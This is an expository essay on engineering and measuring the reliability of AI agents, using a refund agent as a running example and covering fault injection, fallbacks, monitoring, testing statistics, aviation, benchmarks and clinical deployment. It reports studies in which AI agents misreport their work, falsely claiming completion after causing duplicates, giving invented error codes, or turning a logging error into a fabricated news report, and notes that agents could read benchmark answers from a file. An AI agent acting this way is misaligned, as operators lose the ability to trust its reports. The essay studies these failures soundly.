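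A $100 per-refund limit stops a mistaken refund of $1,000 but not one of $40. Unless the shop also limits the daily total, a thousand mistaken $40 refunds can go through.

### Injecting faults

Engineers then cause faults on purpose to see whether the protections work. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) explains that many faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to wait for in live use. Netflix's Chaos Monkey program, for example, randomly shuts down servers to check that the rest of the system can replace them.

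For the refund agent, an obvious fault to inject is a payment request that times out, leaving it unclear whether the money was sent. If the agent retries, it may pay twice, and if it gives up, the customer may get nothing. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) ran 25,930 trials of this kind with nine recent models and six simulated services, including billing, email and support tickets. Li normally instructed the agents to do everything exactly once.

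In some trials, the action had succeeded but the confirmation was lost. Six frontier models repeated the action 0.5% of the time, because they checked the records before trying again. Two weaker models repeated it 18% of the time. The frontier models' checks served the purpose of a safeguard that engineers might otherwise have built.

When the original request was only delayed, the same six models repeated the action in 56% of trials. Li proved that checking alone cannot solve this problem unless the agent knows the longest possible delay. Whether the request was lost or is still on its way, the agent sees a timeout and then finds no payment in the records. If the request was lost, the agent must send it again to complete the job. It has the same evidence if the request is only delayed, so it sends another then too, and both go through. More intelligence doesn't help, because the information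 that distinguishes the two cases has not arrived.

The usual remedy is an *idempotency key*, a label that the agent attaches to a request and reuses if it tries again. The service carries out a request with a given label at most once. When every service that needed keys accepted them, the duplicate rate in Li's tests fell from 28% to 4%. Waiting was a poor substitute when delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours. Checking only after an hour got 84% of tasks exactly right and took 50 simulated minutes on average, while keys attached by software got 94% right in a minute and a half.

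These results bear on premise 3 of the hardening argument, that finding and fixing failures needs its own knowledge. When checking could reveal what had happened, the choice of model accounted for 53% of the explained variation in duplicates. When checking could not reveal this, the choice of model accounted for 8% and the design of the service for 81%. The shop's payment service determines whether it faces this problem. In Li's simulation, repeating a refund had no further effect, and the duplicates came from other actions, such as emails and tickets.

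Besides preventing duplicates, a system needs a way to determine after a crash whether an action happened. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, crashed an agent's software at chosen moments and replayed its requests. Simpler versions of the software repeated the action in 117 of 200 trials, while the version with all the safeguards never did. Xu then switched off the part that checks with the outside service after a crash. The agent still created no duplicates, but in all 100 trials where the crash came just after the action, its software could not determine whether the action had happened. A shop using such software would not pay anyone twice, but after a crash it might not know whether a payment had gone through. The version with all the safeguards ran at about a seventh of the speed of the least protected version.

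Agents handle hidden faults less well than obvious ones. In *AgentCheck* (2026), which tested older models, agents passed about nine in ten trials when a tool visibly failed but only about half when it returned bad data. Fault injection also tests only the faults that someone has thought to list. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) made its list more realistic by drawing on incidents from 1,774 software repositories, but those are still failures that someone had already recorded.

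### Designing a safe fallback

Just as a railway signal turns red when something breaks, the refund agent should pay nothing, save what it knows, pass the case to a person and tell the customer that it has done so. Engineers have to design this response and make sure that the agent's other rules permit it. *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* (2026), from researchers at JPMorgan Chase, found that agents whose rules left them no honest answer gave false ones, such as invented error codes. The paper warned that a single failed database query could put many company chatbots in that position.

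A good fallback can be safer than an imperfect check. In Li's trials, frontier models repeated 28% of the actions that were unsafe to repeat when the records showed them immediately, and 31% when the records showed them after a delay. When the models had no way to check, they repeated only 13%, mostly because they asked a human operator for help. The simulated operator always knew the truth and normally answered in 15 minutes, which most organizations could not match.

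Fallbacks delay some refunds that would otherwise have been wrong, and people have to handle the queued cases. *READY or Not* (2026) compared two agents that performed about equally well on their own. To reach the same 76% reliability target, one needed people to review 39.2% of its cases and the other 29.6%. It is less clear how well reviewers do this job outside experiments. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that researchers have only begun to study it.

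No fallback helps if nothing triggers it. In 90% of Li's trials with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task.

### Shadow deployment and staged release

The shop can now run the agent in shadow deployment, where it handles copies of real requests while clerks continue to make the decisions. Engineers compare the agent's decisions with the clerks' and find requests that no test writer thought of, such as a complaint that consists only of a photograph. But the agent moves no money and customers never see its replies, so the trial cannot show whether it would pay someone twice or how it would respond to a customer who argues.

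*Staged release* exposes the agent to these problems a little at a time. The shop might start with its own employees' orders, move on to 1% of customers and widen access as evidence accumulates. At the 1% stage, with 20 requests a day, a mistake that affects one request in ten would appear almost immediately and do little damage. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 requests would appear about every 500 days, compared with about every five days after full release. Staged release limits the damage from common failures but doesn't reveal the rare ones. It may also end before customers have learned which stories work.

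### Monitoring, rollback and repair

Sculley, Holt and colleagues argued in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015) that tests are not enough when the world keeps changing, and recommended live monitoring with automatic responses. Among other things, they suggested comparing the overall pattern of a model's predictions with what happens. If clerks used to approve 30% of requests and the agent suddenly approves 45%, something has probably changed. This check misses errors that cancel out, such as refusing ten honest customers and paying ten dishonest ones.

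Language models make monitoring harder because they can turn an internal error into a convincing answer. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) calls such failures "fail-plausible". In one incident, a logging bug stored an error page in place of industry news. The agent wrote an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that had not happened and sent it to the user as a routine digest, without setting off an alarm. For refunds, the shop would do better to compare the agent's statements with the payment records than to look for odd wording.

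If monitoring finds a fault, engineers can *roll back* to the previous version of the software, but this doesn't return money the faulty version has already charged. Li counted duplicate charges even when the agent later reversed them, reasoning that "a refunded double charge was still charged."

Engineers then have to find out why the failure happened. Reliability engineers call the formal process a failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) describes a customer-service agent whose logs show which stage of a conversation went wrong, such as the search for a rule or the final choice of answer. Human staff correct unresolved conversations, and the logs supply cases for review and for replay against later versions. The agent does not rewrite its own rules. Incident review prevents repeat failures, but only after the first one has harmed someone,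 and a repair can break something that worked before.

### Hidden technical debt

Sculley and colleagues at Google gave the best-known account of why this work continues after launch. Ward Cunningham had coined *technical debt* in 1992 for the extra work programmers create for later when they hurry. Sculley and colleagues argued that machine learning adds its own technical debt, which is hard to see because it arises between parts of the system rather than in the code of any one part.

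"Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems" sums up one cause of maintenance problems as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". A trained model mixes all its inputs, so a change in one can alter the influence of the rest. Even a correction can do harm. If a shop's records had always overstated delivery times and the model had adjusted to that, fixing the records would make its decisions worse.

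They also pointed out that the model is a small part of a working system. Most of the rest collects and checks data, manages computers, serves answers and monitors the results. A mature system, they wrote, might be at most 5% machine learning code and at least 95% "glue code" that moves data in and out of general-purpose packages. The figure was an illustration, though people often repeat it as a measurement. A line count is a poor guide to where failures come from. The refund agent may rent its model from another company and contain no machine learning code, yet the model can still cause many of its mistakes.

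The code surrounding a model can cause disasters on its own. Sculley and colleagues cited Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete experimental code behaved unexpectedly.

Renting a model adds another difficulty, which Lyu and colleagues call "change nothing, change everything". When the supplier updates the model, the agent behaves differently even though the shop has not changed its own code, prompts or tools. An improved model can also make old safeguards harmful. One of their interviewees compared workarounds for weaker models to "shackles" on stronger ones. Maintenance therefore includes removing safeguards as well as adding them, and engineers have to work out which ones still matter. They would probably keep a limit on payments, but might remove a rule that forces the model to read every order twice.

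### What teams with working agents do

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) examines what teams did in practice between April and November 2025. It draws on interviews with 20 teams and survey answers about 86 systems in production or pilot use. (Melissa Pan, who led this study, is not the Rong Pan of the reliability review.)

Most teams limited their agents' autonomy. Of 60 systems, 68% ran at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 16 of the 20 interviewed teams gave their agents a fixed workflow. Some agents could read live systems but not change them, and others had to pass checks in an isolated copy first. Teams often released agents to their own employees before releasing them to customers. Some also kept old models running beside new ones, because their prompts and tests depended on how the old models behaved and an upgrade could break the workflow.

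Pan and colleagues report that 74% of respondents relied mainly on human evaluation. That figure comes from only 31 respondents, who could choose several methods, and 52% also used a language model as a judge. It is therefore better evidence that human checking was common than that it was the main method.

The study has other limits. Pan and colleagues found many participants through their own professional networks and events, and most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas. They studied agents that had reached users, without a comparison group of failed agents, so the results cannot show that short workflows cause success, since failed projects may have used them too. The models are also more than a year old.

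The study by Lyu and colleagues is newer and of similar size, with 20 interviews between February and May 2026 and a survey of 80 people. It covers only software-engineering agents. Fifteen of the interviewees worked at large technology companies, and 55 of the survey respondents came through Prolific, an online recruitment service. The study's ratings of safeguards are opinions, not measured effects. Still, 18 of the 20 interviewees said they lacked a trustworthy way to tell whether their agent's work was good. Some teams knowingly left out protections that would slow the agent down.

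The ten-step limit may already be out of date. *Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments* (Lorica, 2026) describes how the bank DBS prepares credit memos with chains of 70 to 80 specialised agents, although people remain responsible for the final analysis. Lyft doesn't script every step its agents take, but it sends sensitive cases about fraud or safety to staff. Lorica concludes that companies should limit an agent's authority more than its reasoning, and cautions that most published results come from vendors or the companies themselves. If these cases are typical, teams now let agents work for longer but still limit what they may decide.

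### Which classical methods carry over

Pan, Hong and Xie conclude that reliability engineers can keep most of their methods but have to redefine what they measure. For the refund agent, the main changes would be:

| Classical method | Use for the refund agent | What has to change |
|---|---|---|
| FMEA | List how refunds can go wrong | Include memory, permissions and the joins between tools |
| Accelerated testing | Apply more stress than normal use would | Stress means reworded requests, planted notes and tool faults instead of heat or vibration |
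| Failure rates | Count wrong refunds over time | Divide by requests or tool calls instead of hours of operation |
| Reliability growth | Check that repairs reduce the rate | A repair may be a new prompt, policy or model |
| Reliability case | Argue in writing that the agent is fit for its task | The evidence expires when the model, data or tools change |

The division in the third row is important. Pan, Hong and Xie reanalysed reports of test drivers taking over from self-driving cars in California between December 2017 and November 2019. Waymo had 224 takeovers and Zoox had 58, but Waymo's cars had driven much further, so its rate was 0.083 per thousand miles, compared with 0.593 for Zoox. Similarly, a shop that learns of 12 wrong refunds can't tell whether its agent is improving unless it also knows how many requests the agent handled.

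Their most demanding proposal is to count a correct answer as a failure if the model reached it by unsound reasoning. This makes sense for refunds, since an agent that pays the right customer by guessing will eventually pay the wrong one. But sound reasoning is hard to measure because, as they acknowledge, the reasoning a model writes down may not be how it reached the answer. It is easier to check that the agent looked up the order before paying, and the shop's logs already record that step.

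Engineers believe they most lack field data linking each failure to the amount of use, the software version and the tools involved. Until they have these data, they regard careful handling of an agent's information, memory and actions as "sound engineering practices rather than controls with quantified effects on field reliability". Li and Xu measured how much particular safeguards help in simulated services, but a shop cannot yet look up how many wrong refunds those safeguards would prevent among its own customers.

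## How much testing shows that a system is dependable, and do more capable AI models pass?

Without field data, a shop has to estimate from tests how many wrong refunds its agent will pay. Confirming a failure rate one-tenth as high takes about ten times as many tests.

### Steps and attempts

Suppose a task has *n* steps, every step has to succeed, and each succeeds with probability *p* regardless of the others. Then

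chance of finishing the task = pⁿ

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right finishes 90% of ten-step tasks but only 37% of hundred-step tasks. The bank DBS uses a chain of about 75 agents for credit memos. If a 75-agent chain got 99% of its steps right and nobody checked the work, only 47% of the memos would be free of errors. To finish 95% of hundred-step tasks, an agent has to get 99.95% of its steps right.

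The formula is too pessimistic for agents that correct their own mistakes. If the agents in the chain caught and repaired nine in ten errors, 93% of the memos would be clean. Mistakes also tend to cluster. An agent that looks up the wrong customer will get several later steps wrong, but this spoils only one task, while the same number of independent errors might spoil several.

Repeating a whole task raises a different question, which is whether one success is enough. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and *pass^k* is the chance that all of them do:

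pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

For an agent that succeeds nine times in ten, the two soon part company:

| Attempts | At least one succeeds (pass@k) | All succeed (pass^k) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 99% | 81% |
| 4 | 99.99% | 66% |
| 8 | Almost 100% | 43% |
| 16 | Almost 100% | 19% |

Pass@k is the right measure for a mathematician whose software can check a proof, because failed attempts only use computing time. The shop needs pass^k because each customer gets one answer, and the shop cannot process a refund sixteen times and keep the best result.

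The table assumes that the agent has the same 90% chance on every request. Another agent might handle nine kinds of request perfectly and always fail on the tenth, such as refunds to gift cards. Its pass@k and pass^k both stay at 90%, however often the test is repeated. A benchmark that runs each task once gives the two agents the same score, although the shop could make the second agent safe by sending every gift-card refund to a clerk.

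### What a clean record proves

Suppose the refund agent handles *n* test requests without a single failure. If its true failure rate is *F*, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − F)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible, statisticians commonly set this chance at 5%:

(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − F) ≈ 3 / F

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, for small *F*, ln(1 − F) is close to −F. Solving for *F* gives the *rule of three*: after *n* trials without a failure, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. An agent with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of completing all *n* trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n.

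A run of 300 requests without a failure therefore supports the claim that at most one request in 100 fails. To support a claim of one in 10,000, the shop needs 30,000 requests without a failure. That takes 15 days at its full 2,000 requests a day, but four years at the 1% stage of a staged release, with 20 requests a day.

Even this arithmetic is optimistic, because it assumes that test requests resemble real ones, that one request does not affect the next, and that someone would recognise a failure. A chatbot with millions of users accumulates trials quickly, but they count as evidence only if someone checks the answers.

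### Where 275 million miles comes from

The best-known use of this reasoning concerns driverless cars. Two researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, asked in 2016 how far such cars would have to drive to prove that they were safe. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, took human drivers as the standard. In 2013 American traffic killed 1.09 people for every 100 million miles driven, so the rule of three gives

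n ≈ 3 / (1.09 / 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance. If they killed no one in that time, we could conclude only that they were probably no worse than human drivers.

Measuring the death rate takes much longer than showing that it is below a given limit. For a count of *x* deaths, the margin of error is about 1.96/√x of the count, so a margin of 20% requires about 96 deaths. If the cars were as dangerous as human drivers, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Safer cars would need even more miles because deaths would be rarer.

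Less serious harms are easier to test for. Drivers reported 77 injuries per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a fleet matches that rate. Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode by the end of 2015, with two crashes that injured someone. The required distance also depends on how much doubt people accept. Car makers sometimes use 50% confidence for components, which would cut the required distance from 275 million miles to about 64 million.

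Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers of driverless cars "cannot simply drive their way to safety" before selling them. RAND's accompanying article, *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), warned that it might be impossible to gauge safety accurately until many of the cars were on the road. Driverless fleets have since grown well beyond a hundred cars.

One objection to the calculation is that it assumes nothing is known about the car except its mileage. A researcher who had reworked the problem with colleagues raised this objection in December 2025, in a discussion headed *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* on a mailing list for safety engineers. Any company developing such a car would take many precautions, and these give some confidence before the car drives its first mile. But the researcher added that strong claims remain hard to prove, because confidence after a period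 of safe driving depends heavily on how much confidence people could justify beforehand.

### Why more testing does not solve it

The software reliability specialists Littlewood and Strigini had worked through that dependence more than twenty years earlier, in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993). They considered the requirement that critical equipment on a civil aircraft should suffer fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. They thought this reasonable because, at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

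They asked what an observer should believe after watching a program run for *t₀* hours without failing. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the program, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 without failure and a 10% chance of running another 9,000. To have an even chance of a billion more failure-free hours, it must already have run for a billion, which is about 114,000 years. Running many copies at once shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total hours of testing needed. An observer who starts out confident needs less testing, but then most of the final confidence comes from the starting belief. For example, someone who wants an even chance of a million failure-free hours but can test for only a thousand must already believe in those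 odds before testing begins.

Finding and fixing faults runs into a similar limit. Littlewood and Strigini analysed the test record of a command and control program whose engineers tried to repair it after every failure. After the 40th failure, the program was expected to run for 289 time units before the next one, and testing had taken 22 times that long. After the 130th, the expected time had risen to 1,054 units, but testing had taken 70 times that long. Engineers find and remove the faults that cause frequent failures first, then wait longer and longer for the rest to appear. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and only another long run without failures would rule that out.

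Engineers have other kinds of evidence, but each also falls short. Even if a development method has produced a highly dependable system all ten times it was used, someone who started with no opinion about the method would still put the chance of failure the next time at 1 in 12. Several teams can write separate versions of a program to check one another, but the versions tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. A mathematical proof applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, so the proof can be sound while the description is wrong. Combining all this evidence helps, but not by the several orders of magnitude needed to meet the requirement.

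The argument was that such reliability is hard to confirm before years of use have demonstrated it, not that software could never be that reliable, as some people thought. Before a large outage in January 1990, American telephone switches had reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year. In a newsletter retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) also denied that they had set a fixed numerical limit. They wrote that faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical, but that the doubt was now whether the simulation was accurate rather than whether the test was long enough. For some systems, society could openly decide to accept the risk of a less demanding requirement at first.

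### How airliners became so reliable

Modern airliners seem to be a counterexample, because by the logic of tests and models their reliability ought to be impossible. Downer starts from this puzzle in *Rational Accidents* (2023). He gave a shorter account of his answer a year later in *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, written after a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX in flight. There he estimates from accident records that airliners' critical systems run for more than a billion hours, on average, between failures.

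Downer describes the path to very high reliability as a "march of nines". A system that works 99.99% of the time has to cope with whatever happens once in 10,000 hours. Adding another nine means coping with what happens once in 100,000 hours, such as an odd combination of inputs or a material that corrodes in an unexpected way. With each nine, the engineers' tests and models are more likely to be missing something important.

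Aircraft manufacturers closed the gap by spending decades investigating crashes and near misses to find what their tests had missed. This worked only because they kept designs stable, so that what they learned from one aircraft still applied to the next. To do that, they delayed or gave up new materials and layouts that promised a commercial advantage.

Arithmetic supports him on stability. By the rule of three, showing that a system fails no more than once in a billion hours takes three billion hours without a failure. A fleet of 10,000 airliners of a single type, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take a century to accumulate that many. No type has such a record when it enters service, so confidence in a new airliner depends on the records of older ones, which are relevant only as far as the new design resembles theirs.

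Downer's answer is therefore compatible with that of Littlewood and Strigini, who also counted small steps from trusted designs among the reasons for confidence. Neither answer offers a way to know in advance that a radically new system is extremely reliable. In *The Aviation Paradox*, Downer (2017) contrasted airliners with nuclear reactors, arguing that we can "know" airliners but not reactors, which are far fewer and more varied.

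He also thinks the achievement can erode. Early reports suggested that the Boeing panel had been missing its bolts, an ordinary mistake that inspection should catch long before the harder work on reliability begins. Regulators cannot fully enforce the habits he describes, because someone has to judge whether a design change is "light", and a lot of money depends on the answer.

To copy the airlines, an AI developer would have to keep a model in service for years and change it slowly. Instead, developers replace models within months, hoping the next one will be better at everything. If more capable models were also more reliable, developers would not need a long service record.

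### Fifteen models, five runs per task

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) at Princeton University tested that hope in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that an assistant answers by browsing the web, reading files and running code. τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline, and they kept only the 26 of its 50 tasks that earlier researchers had found free of errors. Each agent attempted every task five times.

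They divided reliability into four parts. *Consistency* is whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task, and *robustness* is whether it copes with reworded requests, faulty tools and changed data formats. *Predictability* is whether its stated confidence matches its results, and *safety* is how often and how badly it breaks rules. The overall score averages the first three. They kept safety separate because an average could hide a rare disaster.

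One measure, *outcome consistency*, depends only on the share *p* of attempts at a task that succeed:

outcome consistency = (2p − 1)²

For p = 0.9 this is (1.8 − 1)² = 0.64. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. With five attempts, a task with one failure scores 0.36, and a task with two failures scores 0.04. Measuring with only five attempts slightly inflates the score. An agent with a true 90% chance of success on every task would average about 0.71 instead of 0.64, because it would succeed all five times on many tasks.

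The final version corrects an earlier one. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, four readers noticed that the original formula gave a score of zero to every task on which an agent's results varied at all. The group also found that agents could get the GAIA answers from a file on the test machine or from websites that had copied the benchmark. They blocked access to both, added newer models, and reached the same broad conclusion.

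Over 24 months, rapid gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. The improvement was moderate on τ-bench and barely noticeable on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Newer models broke fewer rules, and their average confidence came closer to their average success rate, but they improved little at giving the same result twice or, on GAIA, at telling which of their answers were wrong. Most models coped well with broken tools, but many still did worse when someone reworded the request. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to attempt a task.

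How small the gains look depends partly on the scale. Princeton lists overall reliability scores from 0.69 to 0.87, while accuracy runs from 17% to 80%. But robustness makes up a third of the reliability score, and even the weakest agent there scored 0.84, which leaves little room for improvement. It is also possible to compare shortfalls. The least reliable agent was 0.31 short of a perfect score and the most reliable was 0.13 short, a reduction of 58%. The same two agents failed 83% and 25% of their tasks, a reduction of 70%. By that comparison reliability still lags, but not by much. (The two agents are the ends of a ranking, so this is not a trend over time.)

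Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of measures is subjective, that two benchmarks are a narrow sample, and that they ran each model with only one set of supporting software. Even if an agent had completed all 26 τ-bench tasks every time, by the rule of three it could still fail on up to about one in nine tasks of that kind, because repeating a task shows little about how the agent would do on different ones.

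Their "reliability" differs from the classical kind, which engineers express as a probability of working without failure. They think engineers cannot yet calculate that probability for agents, because there is no agreed definition of failure and no list of the requests an agent will receive. In the meantime, they offer measures of behaviour designed so that higher accuracy does not automatically raise the score.

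### Easy questions, sixteen times in a row

A newer test comes closer to measuring reliability in the everyday sense of getting the answer right every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) has 544 questions that most people find easy. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three close variants that need the same skill but might have different names or a different layout.

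The Google researchers asked each of 18 models every question six times. They used the six answers to estimate pass^4, the chance that four attempts would all be right. If a model got five of the six right, for example, only 5 of the 15 possible sets of four contain no wrong answer, so its pass^4 is one third. The strictest score, called the reliability floor, requires four correct attempts at each of the four questions in a family, or 16 correct answers.

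| Model | One attempt | Four attempts at one question, all right | Sixteen attempts across a family, all right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

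The five best models, shown in the first five rows, scored 96% to 98% on a single attempt and averaged 85.8% on the strictest measure. All five solved at least one question in every family, so they rarely lacked the skill altogether. In most of the families that a leading model failed, it answered three of the four questions correctly on all six attempts and missed the fourth at least once.

Visual mistakes, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a direction, accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning did little to reduce them. Switching Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high effort raised its strictest score from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual ones. To raise worst-case performance, developers therefore have to improve the model's perception as well as give it more time to reason.

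The scores do not predict how often these models fail in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of several models had already got it wrong. Sixteen of the 18 models in the final test came out after they had finished writing the questions, so the selection is less unfair to those models, but the questions are still not a sample of everyday requests.

People also make mistakes on these questions. Working alone without a calculator, the human testers got 90.8% of the original questions right, even after the researchers had dropped every question that fewer than three of four testers could solve. The best models scored higher on a single attempt. The researchers did not ask the testers to answer the questions 16 times, so the exam cannot show whether models are less consistent than people.

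The exam also shows how short a model's service record can be. In the summer of 2026, the researchers used Gemini 3.5 Flash to help choose question variants. Google had retired the model and was sending its traffic to a successor before they ran the final tests.

### From 2.5% to 41.3% of freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index gives a much more favourable picture of progress. It tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid for, and measures how often their work is judged at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%.

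An agent must get many things right in succession to finish a long project, so some of this gain is probably in reliability. If a project had 100 independent steps, an agent with a 2.5% success rate would get 96.4% of its steps right, and one with a 41.3% success rate would get 99.1% right. The error rate per step would have fallen to about a quarter of its earlier level in 13 months, and the ratio would be much the same for any large number of steps. Real projects don't fit this calculation exactly, because some early failures must have come from skills that the agents lacked completely, and learning a missing skill is different from making fewer slips.

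A client also cannot use the success rate alone to decide which projects to hand over. If an agent always completes the same 41% of projects, the client can rely on it for those. But if it has a 41% chance of completing each project, it would complete the same one twice in a row only 17% of the time, and the client would have to check everything.

### Is reliability just more capability?

A separate measure of reliability is useful while models still make mistakes, because two models with equal accuracy can fail in very different ways, as the two refund agents do. If accuracy keeps rising like this, the measure may become unnecessary. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a model with perfect accuracy wouldn't need it, since a model that is always right is also perfectly consistent and can truthfully claim complete confidence every time. But they argue that current models are far from perfect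 on realistic tasks, and will probably remain so because researchers keep writing harder benchmarks.

The point about harder benchmarks is the weaker part of the reply. Researchers may need harder tests every year, but matching a shop's refunds does not get harder. On a fixed task, a model can get close enough to perfect accuracy for the objection to apply. The first row of *Humanity's First Exam* gives an example: GPT-6.2 Astra was right on 97.8% of single attempts and on all four attempts 97.5% of the time. It hardly ever gave a right answer once and a wrong one later, so repeating a question revealed very little about that model. Across the exam, single-attempt accuracy also predicted the strictest score well. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon tied on single-attempt accuracy, and their strictest scores differed by less than the margin of error.

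The disagreement is partly about what "reliability" means. Kelly and colleagues count every wrong answer as unreliability, so their floor has to rise as accuracy approaches 100%. The Princeton group gives full marks for consistency to an agent that always fails. Greater capability therefore almost guarantees reliability by the first definition but may not improve it by the second. The shop cares about both because it wants few wrong refunds and wants to know where they will occur.

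The other part of the reply is better supported, because skill at difficult work does not always carry over to easy work. In Anthropic's figures for the Remote Labor Index, Claude Fable 5.2 completed about twice as many paid projects as GPT-6 Astra, which scored around 21%. But on the strictest measure of *Humanity's First Exam*, which includes easy tasks such as counting mugs, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7% and GPT-6 Astra scored 83.4%. The margins of error overlap, and a few of Claude Fable 5.2's failures were refusals or answers that ran out of space. Without those failures, it would have scored 76.9%, still below GPT-6 Astra.

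There are also failures that no model can prevent, however capable it is, such as the duplicates in Li's trials that occurred when a delayed request looked the same as a lost one.

The accuracy an agent needs depends on who checks its work. An agent that is right 90% of the time can be a good assistant to a clerk who reads every answer, but a bad replacement for the clerk. In *New Paper*, a post about the earlier version of their paper, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan put the requirement for unsupervised, high-stakes work at between 99.9% and 99.999%. They expected the step from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as the step from 90% to 99%, so they did not believe a straight-line projection of their own results, which would reach perfect reliability in three years. Their expectation resembles Downer's march of nines, though they added that "time will tell".

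Even if a model reached those levels, current benchmarks could not confirm it. Showing 99.9% reliability takes about 3,000 independent trials without a failure, and showing 99.999% takes about 300,000. A model that answered all 544 questions of *Humanity's First Exam* correctly at the first attempt could still get one in 180 similar questions wrong.

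## What happened when AI results were put to work in clinics, weather offices and cars?

Systems in regular use can provide some of the evidence that benchmarks cannot. By 2026, people had used AI in clinics, weather offices and cars long enough to measure its effects. The research results took very different amounts of time to reach regular use, and something other than the model often caused the delay.

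### Eye screening in Thailand

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness if nobody catches the damage early. Thailand's health ministry aims to screen 60% of people with diabetes every year. According to *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, an article in MIT Technology Review, the country had about 4.5 million patients and only 200 retinal specialists. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere, a process that could take up to ten weeks. A Google Health model detected signs of the retinal damage with more than 90% accuracy and could, in principle, give a result in under ten minutes.

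Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at 11 Thai clinics that used the model. It rejected more than a fifth of the images. Its developers had trained it on high-quality images and designed it to reject any below a certain quality to keep it accurate. The nurses were scanning dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. *From Proof of Concept to Production*, a letter to AI developers about the study, mentions clinics that took the images with the ceiling lights on.

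Giving no result was a safe fallback because the model could not miss disease in an image it did not assess, but patients then had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. Under the old arrangement, a specialist would have received the photograph and might have been able to read it, so some of these patients may have been worse off with the AI. Nurses resented sending people away when they could see no sign of disease, and they lost time retaking photographs. The clinics also had to upload every image over the internet. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that the clinic had screened only ten in the first two hours.

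Google's team began designing new routines with the clinics. For example, nurses might use their own judgement in borderline cases, and engineers might adjust the model to accept imperfect images.

The answers the model did give were good. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) tested it on 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020, while regional specialists checked every image as a precaution. The model caught 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 84.8% for the specialists, and the two were equally good at identifying patients without such disease.

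The laboratory accuracy therefore held up in the clinic, which counts against premise 2 of the hardening argument for diagnoses. The failures were that some patients got no diagnosis at all, and the accuracy figures don't show how much of that problem remained. The study left out patients whose eyes nobody could photograph. Among the rest, the 31.5% referred to a specialist combines cases of eye disease, poor vision and photographs too poor to grade.

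Regular service took years longer. Google started working with an Indian eye hospital in 2017 and a Bangkok hospital in 2018. By February 2025, its model had helped with more than 600,000 screenings worldwide. That month, Google agreed with a licensing partner to support about a million free screenings in Thailand over ten years (Wang, 2025, *Google and Perceptra partner for 1 million AI screenings*). That is about 100,000 a year, less than 4% of the 2.7 million a year that the ministry's goal would require for 4.5 million patients.

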